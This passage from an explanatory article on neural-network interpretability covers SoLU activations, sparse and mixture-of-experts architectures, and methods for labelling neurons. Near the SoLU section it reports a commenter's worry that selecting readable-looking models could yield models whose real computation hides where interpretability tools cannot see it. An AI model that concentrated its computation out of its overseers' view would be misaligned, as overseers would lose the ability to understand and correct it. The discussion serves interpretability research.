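The feature is back to its original strength, although it has no neuron of its own. LayerNorm would erase a feature that raised every neuron equally, because it subtracts the mean and so turns (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) into zeros. But a model can easily avoid this by having the feature lower some neurons and raise others.

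The loophole follows from the algebra. Call the sum in the softmax Z. It changes from token to token, but for any one token it is the same for every neuron in the layer, so

SoLU(x) = (1/Z) × x · exp(x)

LayerNorm removes the overall size of a vector, so LN(αy) = LN(y) for any positive number α. With y = x · exp(x) and α = 1/Z, this gives

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The softmax denominator therefore changes only the activations that a researcher sees before the LayerNorm. A model trained with x · exp(x) and the same LayerNorm would produce the same outputs, apart from rounding.

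The exponential still gives strong neurons an advantage in this version. A dot product of 1 gives 1 × exp(1) = 2.7, and a dot product of 4 gives 4 × exp(4) = 218, so an input four times as large produces an output 80 times as large. The LayerNorm then suppresses the other neurons, because one very large activation raises the standard deviation by which it divides the whole layer.

The spread feature has a large effect on tokens where no neuron is strongly active and almost none on tokens where one is. To see this, add a fifth neuron to the example. If its dot product is 0, SoLU and LayerNorm together turn (1, −1, 1, −1, 0) into about (1.22, −0.90, 1.22, −0.90, −0.64), and the gap between the raised and lowered neurons is 2.12. If its dot product is 5, the result is about (−0.495, −0.505, −0.495, −0.505, 2.00), and the gap is only 0.01.

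Elhage and colleagues proposed that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Upper-tier features have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present, while lower-tier features are spread over many neurons and matter mainly when the upper tier is inactive. The researchers described the lower tier as "smuggled" through SoLU in small activations.

### Performance from 1 to 64 layers

A model is easy to make more readable if it is allowed to perform worse. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that one could replace the whole network with a linear regression. To show that SoLU with LayerNorm does not make models perform worse, they trained pairs of models with 1 to 64 layers (about 10 million to 50 billion parameters). The models in each pair differed only in their activation function and the extra LayerNorm that comes with SoLU.

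They converted each difference in prediction error into a multiplier on the model's effective size. If a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters predicted text as well as a baseline model with 2 billion, for example, its multiplier would be 2. All the multipliers fell between 0.95 and 1.05, and the largest model's was 1.01. On seven other tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, neither kind of model was better overall. SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

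If anything, this comparison was slightly unfair to SoLU, because the researchers took their training settings from earlier work on the baseline and did not tune them for the new function. But it also favoured SoLU in one respect, because the baseline had no LayerNorm in the middle of its MLPs. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) found in *NormFormer* that ordinary transformers improve with one there. With this and two other normalization steps added to each layer, a model with 1.3 billion parameters reached the same error 24% faster. The extra LayerNorm could therefore hide part of the performance loss from SoLU, since GELU models would have gained from it too.

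### The blinded test

To compare how readable the neurons were, Elhage and colleagues took 60 random neurons from the baseline and 60 from the SoLU model at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). They added 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660.

Three of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages on which it was strongly active, with the tokens highlighted in shades of red according to the activation. They had one to two minutes to find a rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music. If the rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, they marked the neuron as interpretable.

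In the models with up to 40 layers, raters marked about 35% of baseline neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. With 240 neurons of each kind, a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60. Two identical models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time, so the test doesn't show that SoLU helped the largest model. The drop in interpretable SoLU neurons, from about 60% in the smaller models to 42% in the largest, is harder to attribute to chance.

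Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank. To them, the largest model's neurons seemed to represent more sophisticated ideas, which a person might need more than two minutes to recognise. SoLU may also affect training differently in very deep models. Nobody can say whether the benefit returns at larger sizes without testing them, and most models in use today are well above the size at which it shrank.

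The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the baseline and SoLU. Some of the improvement may therefore come from normalization, though 60 neurons are too few to estimate how much.

One rater was less willing than the other two to ignore small activations. This rater marked about 20% of baseline neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, while the others marked about 40% and 60%. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to conclude that SoLU has a larger advantage under a stricter standard. All three raters saw activations from before the extra LayerNorm, where SoLU has already shrunk the weak ones, which would give a strict rater less reason to reject SoLU neurons.

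The same problem affects the whole test. The softmax denominator changes the size of a neuron's activation on one token relative to another, so it can change which 20 passages activate the neuron most strongly. The model with x · exp(x) behaves identically but could have received a different score.

### What the readable neurons did

After the test, Elhage and colleagues browsed the SoLU models' neurons more freely. They found different kinds of neuron at different depths, and said they had been unable to find most of these kinds in earlier models.

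They began with the one-layer model, where a neuron's effect is easiest to check because no later layer changes its output. Leaving aside the final normalization, multiplying the neuron's write vector by the unembedding matrix shows which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. One neuron was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. It raised the logits of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lowered those of ordinary English words. The text that activated the neuron and the tokens it promoted supported the same description, which is much better evidence than either alone.

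In larger models, many neurons in the early layers rejoined words that the tokenizer had split. One was active on "ing" when it followed "Trend". Others distinguished different uses of the same token. Three neurons were active on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none of them responded to the English verb. Separate neurons also responded to the character "<" in Python code, in chat logs and in web pages. SoLU seemed to make the biggest difference in early layers, since the same researchers had put considerable effort into understanding early neurons in ordinary models and made almost no progress.

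Neurons in the middle layers represented more abstract concepts. One responded to numbers, in digits or words, only when they counted people. Others responded to clauses describing music, or seemed to help the model follow the columns of a plain-text table.

Late layers did roughly the reverse of early ones, turning words into the tokens needed to write them. The model's tokenizer splits "stragglers" into "st", "rag" and "glers". A neuron in the last layer was active on "st" and raised the probability of "rag". Another was active on "n" and raised the probability of "app", as part of writing "nappies". In effect, such a neuron gives the model an extra vocabulary entry for a whole word, which the model can use once the earlier text makes that word likely.

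Some neurons seemed to split into more specific ones in larger models. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal (base-16) numbers, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular characters in those numbers, such as "3". Cammarata's image models of different sizes later showed the same pattern.

These are selected examples, and the researchers said they were not highly confident in most of their descriptions. They also did not search the baseline models in the same way. Others have still found the rough ordering from fragments to ideas and back to fragments useful. For instance, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* that early layers are similar across models of different sizes because they all have to reassemble words.

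### The left/right neuron before and after LayerNorm

If the extra LayerNorm restores features that are spread across many neurons, a neuron that is readable before the LayerNorm should be less readable after it. Elhage and colleagues examined a variety of neurons at weak, medium and strong activations. Their strong impression was that readable neurons had many more unexplained activations after the LayerNorm, mostly weak ones.

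To measure this, one of the researchers studied a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about parts of the body. He checked whether about a thousand examples fitted that description, some ranked by the neuron's activation before the LayerNorm and some by its activation after it. Among examples with weak activations, unrelated text was much more common when the activation was measured after the LayerNorm.

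LayerNorm can have this effect because its divisor changes from token to token. After normalization, a tiny activation on a token where all the layer's activations are small can exceed one that was originally larger, on a token where some other neuron is very active.

He did the sorting informally and knew which examples came from which side, so his expectations could have influenced it. The sorting also covered only one neuron. The researchers thought the difference was too striking to be an artefact, and their hypothesis predicts it. If they are right, someone who looks only at the activations before the LayerNorm could believe they understood every feature in the layer while missing many that the model needs.

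A commenter on *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, found this extremely worrying for safety, because researchers who keep whichever methods produce readable-looking models might end up selecting models whose real work happens where the methods can't detect it. The original poster asked whether the features that get their own neurons are the most important ones, in which case losing sight of the others would matter less. The SoLU experiments don't answer that question.

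Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat about the blinded test to their article. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed, like those with SoLU, to make strong activations readable. The test therefore measured neurons in the range where SoLU was most likely to help. The team now considers the strongest activations a poor guide for choosing architectures, and their later work rates activations of every strength.

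The 60% is therefore best read as the share of neurons whose strongest activations have an obvious theme. That is useful to a researcher who wants to find out what a layer can detect, but it is weak evidence of how much of the layer's computation the themes cover.

### Tests by other researchers

Most later work on SoLU used small models that Neel Nanda, one of the original researchers, trained and released. They include pairs of SoLU and GELU models, with one to four layers, that started from the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order. *200 COP in MI*, Nanda's January 2023 list of open problems, suggested using these models to repeat the blinded rating, find a better measure of polysemanticity and look for evidence of smuggling.

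Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, looked for smuggling in the one-layer SoLU model. To find neurons that were weakly active before the LayerNorm but made a large difference to the prediction, they ablated activations after the LayerNorm and measured how much the error rose. They found no distinct group of such neurons. They also picked out tokens where the MLP mattered but no single neuron stood out, and found that the LayerNorm didn't amplify activations more on those tokens than on others.

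This is only weak evidence against smuggling. The team did the work at a hackathon, on a small set of prompts written by ChatGPT, and warned that nobody had checked the results carefully. The first search could also have missed a feature spread thinly over hundreds of neurons, since each neuron might have only a small effect by itself. The team considered the question unresolved.

Brown and colleagues compared SoLU with GELU by joining the first layers of one model to the last layers of another, using Nanda's three- and four-layer models. They trained a linear map to translate between the two residual streams, kept all other weights fixed and measured how well the combined model predicted text. At every layer they tried, SoLU layers followed by GELU layers did worse than GELU layers followed by SoLU layers. They suggest that SoLU reduces a layer's capacity, so its output contains less useful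 information for the rest of the model.

Part of the difference might instead come from the receiving half. A perfect map would make joining any model to itself harmless, but the SoLU model joined to itself did better than the GELU model joined to itself, so GELU layers may be harder to attach to anything. Brown and colleagues reply that both mixed pairs did worse than the GELU model joined to itself, and that difficulty in fitting the map can't fully explain this. The result shows that the two kinds of model represent text differently, but it doesn't show how much less a SoLU layer holds. If a SoLU layer does hold less, SoLU has a drawback that wasn't visible in the equal performance of complete models.

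The most detailed look at individual SoLU neurons came from an automated method. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built a small graph for each of the 18,432 neurons in a six-layer SoLU model. For each neuron, they took ten passages with strong activations, removed the words that didn't affect the activation, and tried likely substitutes for the remaining words. The graph lists the tokens that activate the neuron and the earlier tokens required for that activation. They then used the graph to predict where the neuron would be strongly active in ten other passages.

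They scored the predictions with F1, which is 1 only if a graph predicts every strong activation and no others. The average was 0.68 in the first layer and fell steadily to 0.37 in the last. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier trial on 50 neurons per layer, where the averages were 0.74 in the first layer and 0.42 in the last. Simple lists of each neuron's activating tokens did worse than the graphs in every layer.

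These scores do not measure polysemanticity. Graphs made of exact words will fail on a late neuron that responds to a single broad idea. For example, the method found a neuron that was active on many apparently unrelated tokens, as long as they belonged to a repeated sequence. A rater looking for a shared topic would probably have called it polysemantic, but "repeated text" describes it well.

Other cases are harder to explain away. The graph for one neuron had three disconnected parts, each containing a phrase that activated it strongly: a Dutch phrase built on "de betrokken", the English phrase "a fun, over the top" and the Swedish phrase "kollegers berättigade". So this neuron had no single obvious meaning, even in the range where SoLU works best. Foote and colleagues did not run the method on a GELU model, so their results don't show whether such neurons are rarer with SoLU.

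None of these studies repeats the original comparison. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) provides some indirect support, since it reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores of automatically written neuron descriptions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that SoLU transformers are uncommon and that the graph method of Foote and colleagues is limited because they applied it only to these models.

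### What the cost of SoLU says about superposition

Elhage and colleagues considered their results the first real evidence, though only circumstantial, for superposition over rival hypotheses. Performance fell with plain SoLU, which makes superposition difficult, and recovered with the extra LayerNorm, which makes it possible again. They argue that if the layer had had enough neurons for all its features, training could have given each feature its own neuron, and SoLU should have barely reduced performance.

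The argument assumes that SoLU hurts performance only by suppressing superposition. But as the (4, 1, 4, 1) example shows, SoLU also weakens features that occur together, even when each has its own neuron. If twenty such neurons are equally active on one token and two on the next, plain SoLU divides their values by twenty and then by two. A fixed set of output weights can't correct for both, but LayerNorm can because it rescales each token separately. A layer with no superposition could therefore lose performance under plain SoLU and regain it with LayerNorm. Larger models did lose more performance, which this effect would probably produce because their layers have more neurons sharing the softmax total.

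Shleifer and colleagues' result suggests that some of the recovery may be the ordinary benefit of more normalization. Comparing the SoLU model with a GELU model that has the same extra LayerNorm would test this. If the GELU model predicted text clearly better, SoLU would still hurt performance, and the recovery would look less like the return of superposition.

The left/right neuron is better evidence, because it directly concerns what the weak activations contain. But superposition requires more features than neurons, and unrelated weak activations show only that some features don't line up with neurons. The judgement that they were unrelated also came from one person looking at one neuron, and they may be more related than they seemed, as with the cars and dogs that Cammarata re-examined.

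Later experiments at Anthropic also weaken the case. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that the company trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, since no feature can be spread over several neurons, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues explain this using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is always followed by its own token. The error is the usual one for language models, the negative log of the probability given to the correct token.

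- If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. The other three quarters of the time, it has to divide its probability among three tokens. The average error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens. The average error is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings. This holds whenever the text contains more distinctions than the neuron can make alone, even if no directions overlap. Some of the 40% of SoLU neurons that the raters could not describe may be unreadable for the same reason. If so, closing the LayerNorm loophole would not have made them readable.

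Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make every neuron in a language model monosemantic, but others have kept trying. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) set all but the eight strongest neurons in each layer to zero. Descriptions of the neurons in their small model, trained on children's stories, were correct 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted the text equally well.

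## Other architectures that aim at readable neurons

In the Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, the limit of eight active neurons matters more than the total number of neurons. Without the limit, descriptions were correct only 67% of the time, even though the model had the same 8,192 neurons per layer. But the Sparse Transformer has to be wider than an ordinary model, which needed only 1,024 neurons per layer to predict text equally well.

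The same researchers then trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to reproduce the output of one sparse layer. Each ordinary neuron performed part of the function of about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron combined four unrelated functions, including predicting body parts after "own" and verbs after "they". Compression can therefore produce polysemantic neurons, but in this experiment the sparse features existed before the compression, which may not be true in ordinary training.

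### Sparsely gated linear neurons

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces one large MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer can then hold more parameters without doing more computation per token. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrank each expert to a single neuron and removed its nonlinearity. If the router selects a neuron with read vector **v** and write vector **w**, then

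activation = g × (**v** · **x**)

output = activation × **w**

where g is a score that the router computes from **x**. All other neurons have an activation of 0. In the version with 1.2 billion parameters, each layer has 16 groups of 5,776 neurons, and the router selects eight from each group. That makes 128 active neurons out of about 92,000.

Scoring every neuron separately would use up much of the computation saved. The router instead treats each group as a grid of 76 rows and 76 columns, computes one score per row and one per column, and adds a neuron's row and column scores to get its score. This takes 152 scores per group instead of 5,776.

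A layer of linear neurons is normally pointless because it is equivalent to a single matrix. Here, the router selects different neurons for different tokens, so the matrix changes with the input. The score g also depends on **x**, so each selected neuron is a product of two linear functions, much like a gated neuron without the Swish.

Schug tested the effect of putting a nonlinearity back. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.2 without one, 20.6 with Swish, 20.8 with GELU and 21.1 with ReLU. Schug concludes that the selection step provides enough nonlinearity. That explains why adding more doesn't help, but not why it raises perplexity. A likely reason is that some of the selected neurons contribute nothing. If the router selects a ReLU neuron whose dot product is −2, the neuron outputs zero, and one of the eight places in its group goes unused. A linear neuron would subtract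 its write vector instead. GELU and Swish let some negative values through, which is consistent with their lower perplexity than ReLU, but Schug did not test this explanation.

Schug compared designs at equal compute by training models of several sizes on four budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The comparison included GELU and SwiGLU MLPs, an ordinary MoE layer, and PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts that keep their nonlinearity. Schug reports that linear neurons improved perplexity across the budgets, but describes them only as "competitive" in the detailed results section. The budgets are small, and models trained with the same number of operations can still take different amounts of time to train because current chips are built for dense computation. The sparse layers also need much more memory for their parameters.

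Schug tested readability less directly, by comparing the whole set of router scores on one token with the sets on other tokens in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. The closest matches for "dog" included "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse", while those for "wore" were mostly unrelated. Schug also replaced the scores in prompts such as "The turtle was" with scores from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction moderately towards the other noun's usual adjective, so the sets affect what the model recalls. But Schug did not try to describe neurons one at a time, and a set of neurons can have a clear role even if none of its members does.

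### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections between neurons in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in these models reads and writes only a few coordinates of the residual stream, while an ordinary neuron reads all of them.

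Sparse weights also give the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would make the sparse matrices dense. Gao and colleagues could therefore look for meanings in single coordinates of the stream as well as in neurons.

They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

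The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where a component reads or writes a coordinate) and 9 edges (nonzero weights). It works in three steps:

- In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
- A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
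- The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

A second circuit led to a prediction about new inputs. The model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average. When Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists, the complete model wrongly closed them with one bracket instead of two, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a small circuit alone, because the explanation predicted an error that had not been used to develop it.

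Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not kept them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect to train frontier models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the "quote type" coordinate in the sparse model and mapping that change into the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark.

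### Checks on the sparse models

A small circuit may perform a task without being the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and found that they usually had smaller circuits. But the search could also find a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting the correct pronoun. In another circuit, a node separated questions from statements after pruning but not in the full model.

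Normalization explains part of this. Removing most of the model shrinks the residual vector, so the final LayerNorm scales up what remains, and a few tiny contributions can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the scaling at its value in the complete model, the circuits became much larger. These results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. Drori also replaced deleted activations with zero instead of their average, and suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits.

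In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule describing where the predictions changed. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else undid at most 25%.

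On fresh text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model. The fairest comparison is between two of Drori's models with the same architecture and training data, where rules passed for 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Rules failed for most weights even in the sparse models, but they could refer only to nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight that matters for a broader idea. The test also showed that, in a neuron that seemed simply to detect numbers, some of the nine input weights mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones.

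Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, looked for 106 Python concepts in one of OpenAI's eight-layer sparse models: 43 kinds of syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in objects, such as `print`. Wilam's "neurons" are the 2,048 coordinates of each MLP's output to the residual stream, not the MLP's hidden units. For each concept, Wilam kept the coordinates that were consistently active at the end of code snippets containing it, whatever it was combined with. To separate a construct from its keyword, Wilam used comparison snippets such as `x = 42 # break`, which contain the word but not the construct.

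Every concept had at least one such coordinate at all nine settings tried. A coordinate that is active on all code would qualify for every concept, so this is weak evidence of dedicated circuits. The keyword comparison is more informative. In layer 5, at the strictest setting, 10 of the 16 coordinates (62.5%) for six simple statements, including `import` and `break`, did not respond to the keyword alone. For built-in objects the figure was zero. However, 16 coordinates is a small sample. Wilam did no ablations, so we don't know whether the model uses these coordinates to process the constructs.

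### Monet and later mixture-of-experts designs

Monet, by Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, aims for experts with one meaning each by having a great many of them. Its layers have 262,144 experts, far too many to store separately. In the simpler of two versions, each layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and combines them. Expert (i, j) computes

E(**x**) = V_j f(U_i **x** + b_i) + c_j

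where U_i and b_i belong to the first half, V_j and c_j belong to the second, and f is the nonlinearity. The router scores the two sets of halves separately and multiplies the scores to weight each expert.

The better version of Monet performed slightly worse than an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. It averaged 51.1% over eight benchmarks with 4.1 billion parameters, while the ordinary model averaged 52.0% with 3.8 billion. Replacing the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B with SAE reconstructions lowered its average much more, from 57.1% to 47.3%.

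To test readability, Park and colleagues looked at the tokens for which the router scored each expert highest. For an expert labelled "chemical compounds", these included parts of HClO, SO₂ and CCl₄, but also "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which look more like product names. The expert may therefore respond to the form of a label rather than to chemistry. They also removed groups of experts to suppress particular subjects or languages, and report that general performance did not suffer. This shows separation between large groups of experts, which is easier to achieve than one meaning per expert.

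Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) proposed a later design, MoE-X, in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. It keeps few neurons active within each expert and favours the experts with the sparsest activations. They report that MoE-X has better perplexity than GPT-2 and that its units are more readable than SAE features. *Interpretable by Construction*, a status report on the forum LessWrong, describes a project that builds on Monet and PEER. The project's experts cluster by subject, such as code or biomedical text, but according to the report they do not yet have single meanings.

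Ordinary MoE models may already have some of this advantage, much as Cammarata's image network became readable after improvements made for other reasons. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that a single neuron inside an expert could often detect a concept almost as well as many neurons together, which was much rarer in dense models. The neuron may still respond to other concepts that weren't tested. Whole experts seem harder to match to a single subject. *MoE Lens* (2026) found that only a few experts in DeepSeekMoE specialise strongly in any subject, and *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) labels one expert in another model "programming string manipulation and recipes".

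### Where features could remain hidden

SoLU's extra LayerNorm could restore features spread over many small activations. Limiting the number of active units removes that possibility, but leaves the combinations of active units. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction* gave an example with two units:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | dog |
| 0 | 10 | cat |
| 10 | 10 | bird |

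Neither unit stands for birds, but a later layer can recognise a bird from the pair. Training rewards such codes because they let the model make more distinctions with the same number of active units. The Sparse Transformer can combine eight neurons per layer in this way, and Schug's larger models can combine 128. In an example published with Monet's code, one token activates between 11 and 102 experts. Activation sizes can also carry information. Anthropic's earlier experiment showed that even a limit of one active neuron would not guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning.

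Monet has another weakness because each half belongs to 512 experts. If one part of the router selects first halves 1 and 2 and second halves 3 and 4, it activates all four combinations and cannot activate only (1, 3) and (2, 4). A feature could therefore correspond to a half or to a pattern across several experts, even if one expert's top examples suggest a single subject.

Weight sparsity makes it harder to spread a feature across many coordinates, because a neuron with nine input weights can't directly collect it from hundreds of them. Weight sparsity also applies to attention, which the Sparse Transformer and Schug's design leave dense. Even so, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over small groups of nodes that also did other work, especially in harder tasks. Some features, such as nesting depth, also depended on the size of an activation. Of these designs, weight sparsity most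 limits how features can be spread, but it also needs by far the most compute.

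## Finding out what makes a neuron fire

Most language models have none of these special designs, so researchers have to work out what their neurons mean after training. They usually start by running the model on a large body of text, recording a neuron's activation on every token, and looking for what the tokens with high activations have in common. A label found this way describes when the neuron is active, not how it affects the rest of the model.

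### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest method is to sort tokens by activation and read the top 20 or so in context, as the raters in the SoLU test did. It takes a minute or two, requires no prior guess about the neuron, and often suggests a theme.

The theme of a neuron's top examples may cover very little of what the neuron responds to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". But it was also active on "factors" in "prime factors" and on many other unrelated phrases.

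A neuron's apparent meaning can also change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, Google's 2018 language model. Neurons that seemed to encode one simple concept in one dataset seemed to encode a different one in another. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

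Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 9 on song titles, 8 on descriptions of battles and 7 on recipes. Its top examples would all be song titles in a music magazine, battles in a history book and recipes in a cookbook. Three researchers who each studied one of these corpora would give the neuron clear but incompatible labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the narrowness of common corpora and partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space.

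Their neurons were coordinates of BERT's final-layer vectors, not MLP hidden units, so the figure of 2.5 patterns may not apply to MLPs. But they found the same illusion for linear combinations of neurons, so switching to SAE features does not automatically avoid it.

### Sampling the whole range of activations

A partial remedy is to read weak and medium activations as well. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 for neurons in the 512-neuron ReLU layer of a one-layer transformer, and for features of an SAE trained on that layer. They divided the range from zero to the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. One of the researchers, who didn't know whether he was looking at a neuron or an SAE feature, formed a hypothesis from all the samples and scored how well it fitted each interval. The score also depended on how specific the hypothesis was and whether it fitted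 the next tokens that the unit promoted.

One researcher scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The researchers considered an interval quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median for feature intervals was 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about what made it fire. One neuron in the model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

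Features also did better than neurons in an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude had to judge from a written description whether a neuron or feature would promote a given next token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

These results strongly favour SAE features, but they come from a very small model. Its single layer of 512 neurons is used for every kind of text, so it has to make far more distinctions than it has neurons. Arora and colleagues later found, in much larger models, that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

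Sampling evenly across intervals of equal width still over-represents strong activations. If 95% of a neuron's active tokens fall in the lowest two of 11 intervals, only 18% of the sampled examples come from those two. Even for SAE features, activations in the weaker intervals fitted the hypotheses less well than those in the stronger ones.

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing starts from a concept and searches for neurons that detect it. Researchers collect text labelled for the concept, such as French and non-French passages, and record the activations of a layer's neurons on that text. They train a classifier, or probe, to recognise the concept from the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation.

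Precision and recall measure how well the probe detects the concept. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it detects. High recall with low precision may mean that the neuron represents something broader than the concept, or that it is polysemantic. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower, such as French nouns rather than all French text.

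Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, they looked for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. When they checked a wider range of text, many neurons that had seemed to detect one compound almost perfectly were also active on many unrelated phrases.

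Adding the activations of several neurons solved this. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 4 on "social security". Each also reaches 7 on some other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is 12 for "social security" and at most 7 for anything else, so a threshold of 10 separates them. In the real model, the sum of three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens that the researchers observed.

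They considered this the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. They also found large input weights and strongly negative biases in early layers, as an idealised model of superposition predicts. But the probe adds the neurons' activations in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that any later component of the model reads their sum.

Some neurons in the middle layers appeared to have a single meaning. One was active on French text. Another was active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many other programming languages also use it. Ablating a French neuron in the smallest model raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the largest model, ablating one neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

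Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to be certain that these neurons were monosemantic. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and a search through random text could easily miss a rare second meaning.

The probe's scores can also overstate how specific a neuron is to a rare meaning. Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens from paper titles and 1,000 from elsewhere, and a neuron is active on 950 of the first group and 2 of the second. Its precision is 99.8% and its recall is 95%. But in ordinary text, perhaps one token in a thousand belongs to a paper title. Out of a million tokens, the neuron would be active on 950 title tokens and about 2,000 others, so titles would account for only a third of its activity. In a real case, the researchers found a neuron that identified paper titles with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of its activations. The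 rest were on section titles, so "titles" was a better label than "paper titles".

A probe can also mislead if the comparison text is too easy to tell apart from the target text. If researchers compare politicians' names with random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like a politician neuron. If they use other people's names for the comparison instead, a neuron that responds to anything political will also look like one.

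### Scoring a description by simulation

No one can read examples for every neuron in a large model, and probing only finds concepts that someone thought to test. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and then score its own descriptions. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages on which the neuron was strongly active, with each token's activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a short description.
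2. A language model acting as a simulator sees the description and new passages, but not the activations. It predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The simulated activation is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability that the simulator gives to each.
3. The score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations.

If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

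score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Suppose the description is "words about home loans" and the new passage has six tokens:

| | The | bank | raised | the | mortgage | rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

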